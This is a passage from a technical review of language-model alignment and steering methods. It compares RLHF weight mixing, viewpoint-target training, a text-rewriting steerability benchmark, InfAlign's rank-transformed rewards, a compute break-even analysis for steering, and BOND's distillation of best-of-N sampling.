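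This tuning was not light, since β was 0.01 with rewards scaled from roughly 0 to 1. On summaries, a second pass through the data made the model more steerable than it was after the first. Together with the results on cultural values, this suggests that one-sided training harms steerability more than heavy training does by itself.

The choice of training weights still matters. When Gupta and colleagues mostly sampled extreme weights for the conversation task, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless and could not balance the two. When they mostly sampled even weights for summaries, the model gave nearly the same kind of summary whatever the prompt requested. The method also works only for goals for which the developer has a reward model. The team did not measure how much repeated answers varied at fixed weights.

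Dierking and colleagues propose another change to training, for cases where no viewpoint is specified in the prompt. The developer sets how often each viewpoint should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from that target. In the ideal solution, the share of each viewpoint is a geometric mixture of its share under RLHF and its target share. If RLHF would give two viewpoints 98 and 2 per cent, and the target is an even split, an equally weighted mixture gives 87.5 and 12.5 per cent. Within each viewpoint, answers keep the same relative odds as under RLHF, so the method doesn't restore other kinds of variety. In two early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, it moved the mix of viewpoints closer to the target, but the team hasn't yet tested whether it preserves steerability.

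### Prompting, selection and training on the same task

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on rewriting text. The requests were for changes in four properties that software can measure: reading difficulty, formality, range of vocabulary and length. The benchmark treats the original text, the user's goal and the model's rewrite as points in a space with one dimension per property. Steering error is the distance between the rewrite and the goal.

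Suppose a user asks for text that is 0.3 units harder to read and no more formal, and the model makes it 0.2 units harder and 0.2 units more formal. The steering error is about 0.22. The model also falls a third short of the requested change in difficulty, which the paper calls miscalibration. Side effects are the movement in directions the user didn't request as a share of all movement, here 0.2 out of 0.28, or about 0.71.

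Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effects score of 0.718. Larger models were more accurate in how much they changed the requested property, but they were not much better at leaving other properties unchanged. When asked only to make text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too.

More detailed prompts also improved the size of the change but did not fix the side effects. Best-of-N worked better. With four samples, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median error than any model, including GPT-4.1, had with one. After that, each doubling of N reduced the median error only slightly, by at most 0.031. The test also favored best-of-N, because the software chose the best sample using the true steering error, and most real tasks have no perfect scorer.

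Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with steering error as the penalty. This test used only reading difficulty and formality, so its averages are not comparable with the medians above:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original with best-of-128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
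| After reinforcement learning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training reduced steering error much more than choosing among 128 samples did, and it needed only one sample per request. It did not reduce side effects, but that comparison favours the original model because it copied the source text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases, which the trained model never did. Copying causes no side effects but does not fulfil the request.

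Before training, unusual combinations, such as harder but less formal text, caused more side effects than common ones. Training brought the two to about the same level, mainly because side effects on common combinations grew from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on unusual ones barely changed. Training for control can clearly beat steering alone for a property that many users want to control, but even with a direct reward for accuracy, the properties remained partly linked.

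### Choosing the training reward for best-of-N

Ordinary RLHF improves the average quality of a single answer, which is the wrong target if the developer will use best-of-N later. Suppose model A always gives an answer worth 0.7, while model B gives one worth 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. A has the better average, 0.7 to B's 0.6. With best-of-4 and an accurate scorer, B produces at least one 0.9 answer 94 per cent of the time, so its final answers average 0.86, while A's still average 0.7.

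Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that, for any method of choosing or changing outputs during generation, ordinary RLHF with some transformed reward produces the ideal model for that method. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find that reward, so they look for good approximations.

The first step replaces the raw reward with a rank, u, which is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer better than 90 per cent of the alternatives has a u of 0.9. To estimate it, the team samples 100 answers from the reference model for every training prompt. The second step transforms the rank, and RLHF then uses the result as its reward:

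training reward = exp( t · u )

Simulations suggested a t of 10 for best-of-4 and 5 for best-of-2. With a t of 10, raising an answer's rank from 0.9 to 1 increases the reward about 55 times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Training therefore strongly rewards producing excellent answers more often and gives little reward for improving mediocre ones, which best-of-4 would usually discard anyway.

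The team tested the method on PaLM 2 S, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. They applied best-of-4 to both the trained model and its SFT starting point, then counted how often the trained model won. The win rate was up to 3 per cent higher on helpfulness and up to 8 per cent higher on summaries than with the best existing method at a similar KL divergence, and the methods compared included ordinary RLHF. Because the gain came at a similar divergence, a developer could instead use a larger β to match the existing method's win rate while staying closer to the reference model.

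The same idea can protect against attackers who repeat a harmful request until one attempt succeeds. Here the worst of N answers matters, so Balashankar and colleagues use −exp(−10u), which penalises the lowest-ranked answers most. This raised the worst-of-N win rate on harmlessness by up to 5 per cent.

InfAlign is the clearest evidence for designing training and steering together, because it changes only the training reward and improves the result after steering. But the gains are modest, and the team did not measure variety.

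### When steering costs more than the training it saves

Tuning is mostly a one-time cost, while many steering methods add a cost to every answer:

| Method | Computation per answer, compared with one ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Prompting, MO-ODPO or mixed weights | About the same |
| DeRa, or amplifying a system prompt | About 2 times |
| Best-of-N | N times, plus scoring |

Amplifying a system prompt needs only one model in memory, unlike DeRa. Gupta and colleagues point out that mixing weights can still add work if each user wants a different mixture, because the software then has to build a new model for each request.

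Let S be the training computation that the developer saves, c the computation for one ordinary output token, and m the multiple in the table. Steering adds (m − 1) · c per token, so the saving runs out after this many generated tokens:

break-even = S / ( (m − 1) · c )

A common approximation is that a model with P parameters needs 2P operations to generate a token and 6P to train on one. DPO also runs the reference model over the training data, which adds 2P. If the developer avoids training on D tokens, S is 8P · D and c is 2P, so P cancels:

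break-even = 4D / (m − 1)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a developer skips a DPO run on 200,000 preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each, so D is 200 million. With DeRa, m is 2 and the saving is used up after 800 million generated tokens, or 1.6 million answers of 500 tokens. With best-of-16, it is used up after about 53 million tokens, or 107,000 answers. A service that gives a million answers a day would use up the saving in less than two days with DeRa and in under three hours with best-of-16.

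The real figures depend on the hardware and on how many trial runs the developer avoids. Avoiding ten runs would make the break-even point ten times later. Steering only one answer in ten would have the same effect, which is another reason to adjust steering to the prompt instead of applying it everywhere. The calculation assumes that answers stay the same length. In the ExPO experiment described earlier, amplification added no computation per token but nearly doubled the length of the answers.

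For a popular assistant, lighter tuning combined with DeRa or best-of-N will probably use more total computation than heavy tuning, so it is worth choosing only if it gives better or more varied answers or lets developers change the model's behaviour after training. It is more likely to save computation for a model with few users, or for one that a developer tunes many times before choosing a final version.

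### Moving best-of-N into the weights

A developer can avoid generating N answers per prompt at inference time by training a model to give the same answers as best-of-N from a single sample. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) first shows that best-of-N is close to RLHF. As described earlier, best-of-N weights an answer of rank u by N · u^(N−1) if no two answers tie. Since u^(N−1) equals exp( (N − 1) · log u ), this weighting gives the RLHF optimum for a reward of log u and a β of 1/(N − 1). Best-of-16 is therefore equivalent to RLHF on this reward with a β of about 0.07.

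BOND and InfAlign both start from an answer's rank, u, but transform it in opposite ways. BOND uses log u, which changes most among the worst answers, because the finished model gives only one answer and can't discard a bad one. InfAlign uses exp(10u), which changes most among the best answers, because best-of-N will discard the bad ones later.

BOND trains the model to minimize a combination of two measures of its distance from the best-of-N distribution. Minimizing the first amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the winning samples. This encourages the model to cover every kind of answer best-of-N might give, but can spread probability too widely. Minimizing the second works like reinforcement learning and encourages the model to give only answers that best-of-N makes likely, but can make it collapse onto a few of them. In an experiment with a small T5 model trained to write summaries, an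 equal mix brought the model close to best-of-8 on both measures.

The practical version repeatedly trains the model to imitate best-of-2, while slowly updating the comparison model toward the trained one. Two exact rounds would be equivalent to best-of-4, and ten to best-of-1,024. On Gemma 7B, this produced higher rewards than a standard RLHF algorithm at the same KL divergence. Google used the method for the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma 1.1.

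A perfect copy of best-of-N would be exactly as varied as best-of-N itself, but variety could still be lost if training copies the distribution inaccurately, especially if the second measure dominates. Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety, as Kirk and colleagues' comparison of RLHF with best-of-16 suggested. The main experiments by Sessa and colleagues measured reward and divergence rather than variety, so we can't tell from them whether BOND avoids this loss.

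Repeating the distillation is another risk, because it removes the limit that sampling compute normally places on N. BOND presents steady movement away from the reference model as an advantage, because developers don't have to fix a penalty for that movement in advance. But a developer who wants varied answers would have to decide when to stop.

Ranking can also exaggerate differences that don't matter. Suppose all the answers to a story prompt have rewards within 0.01 of one another. Ordinary RLHF with a β of 0.1 would change the odds between any two of them by at most about 10 per cent. Best-of-16 would choose from the top half of the ranking more than 99.99 per cent of the time, even if the order were mostly noise in the reward model. With ordinary best-of-N, the developer can set N to 1 for stories and 16 for medical questions. BOND builds one strength into the weights for every prompt.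 A developer who keeps the original SFT model could weaken the effect with DeRa, but would then have to run two models again.
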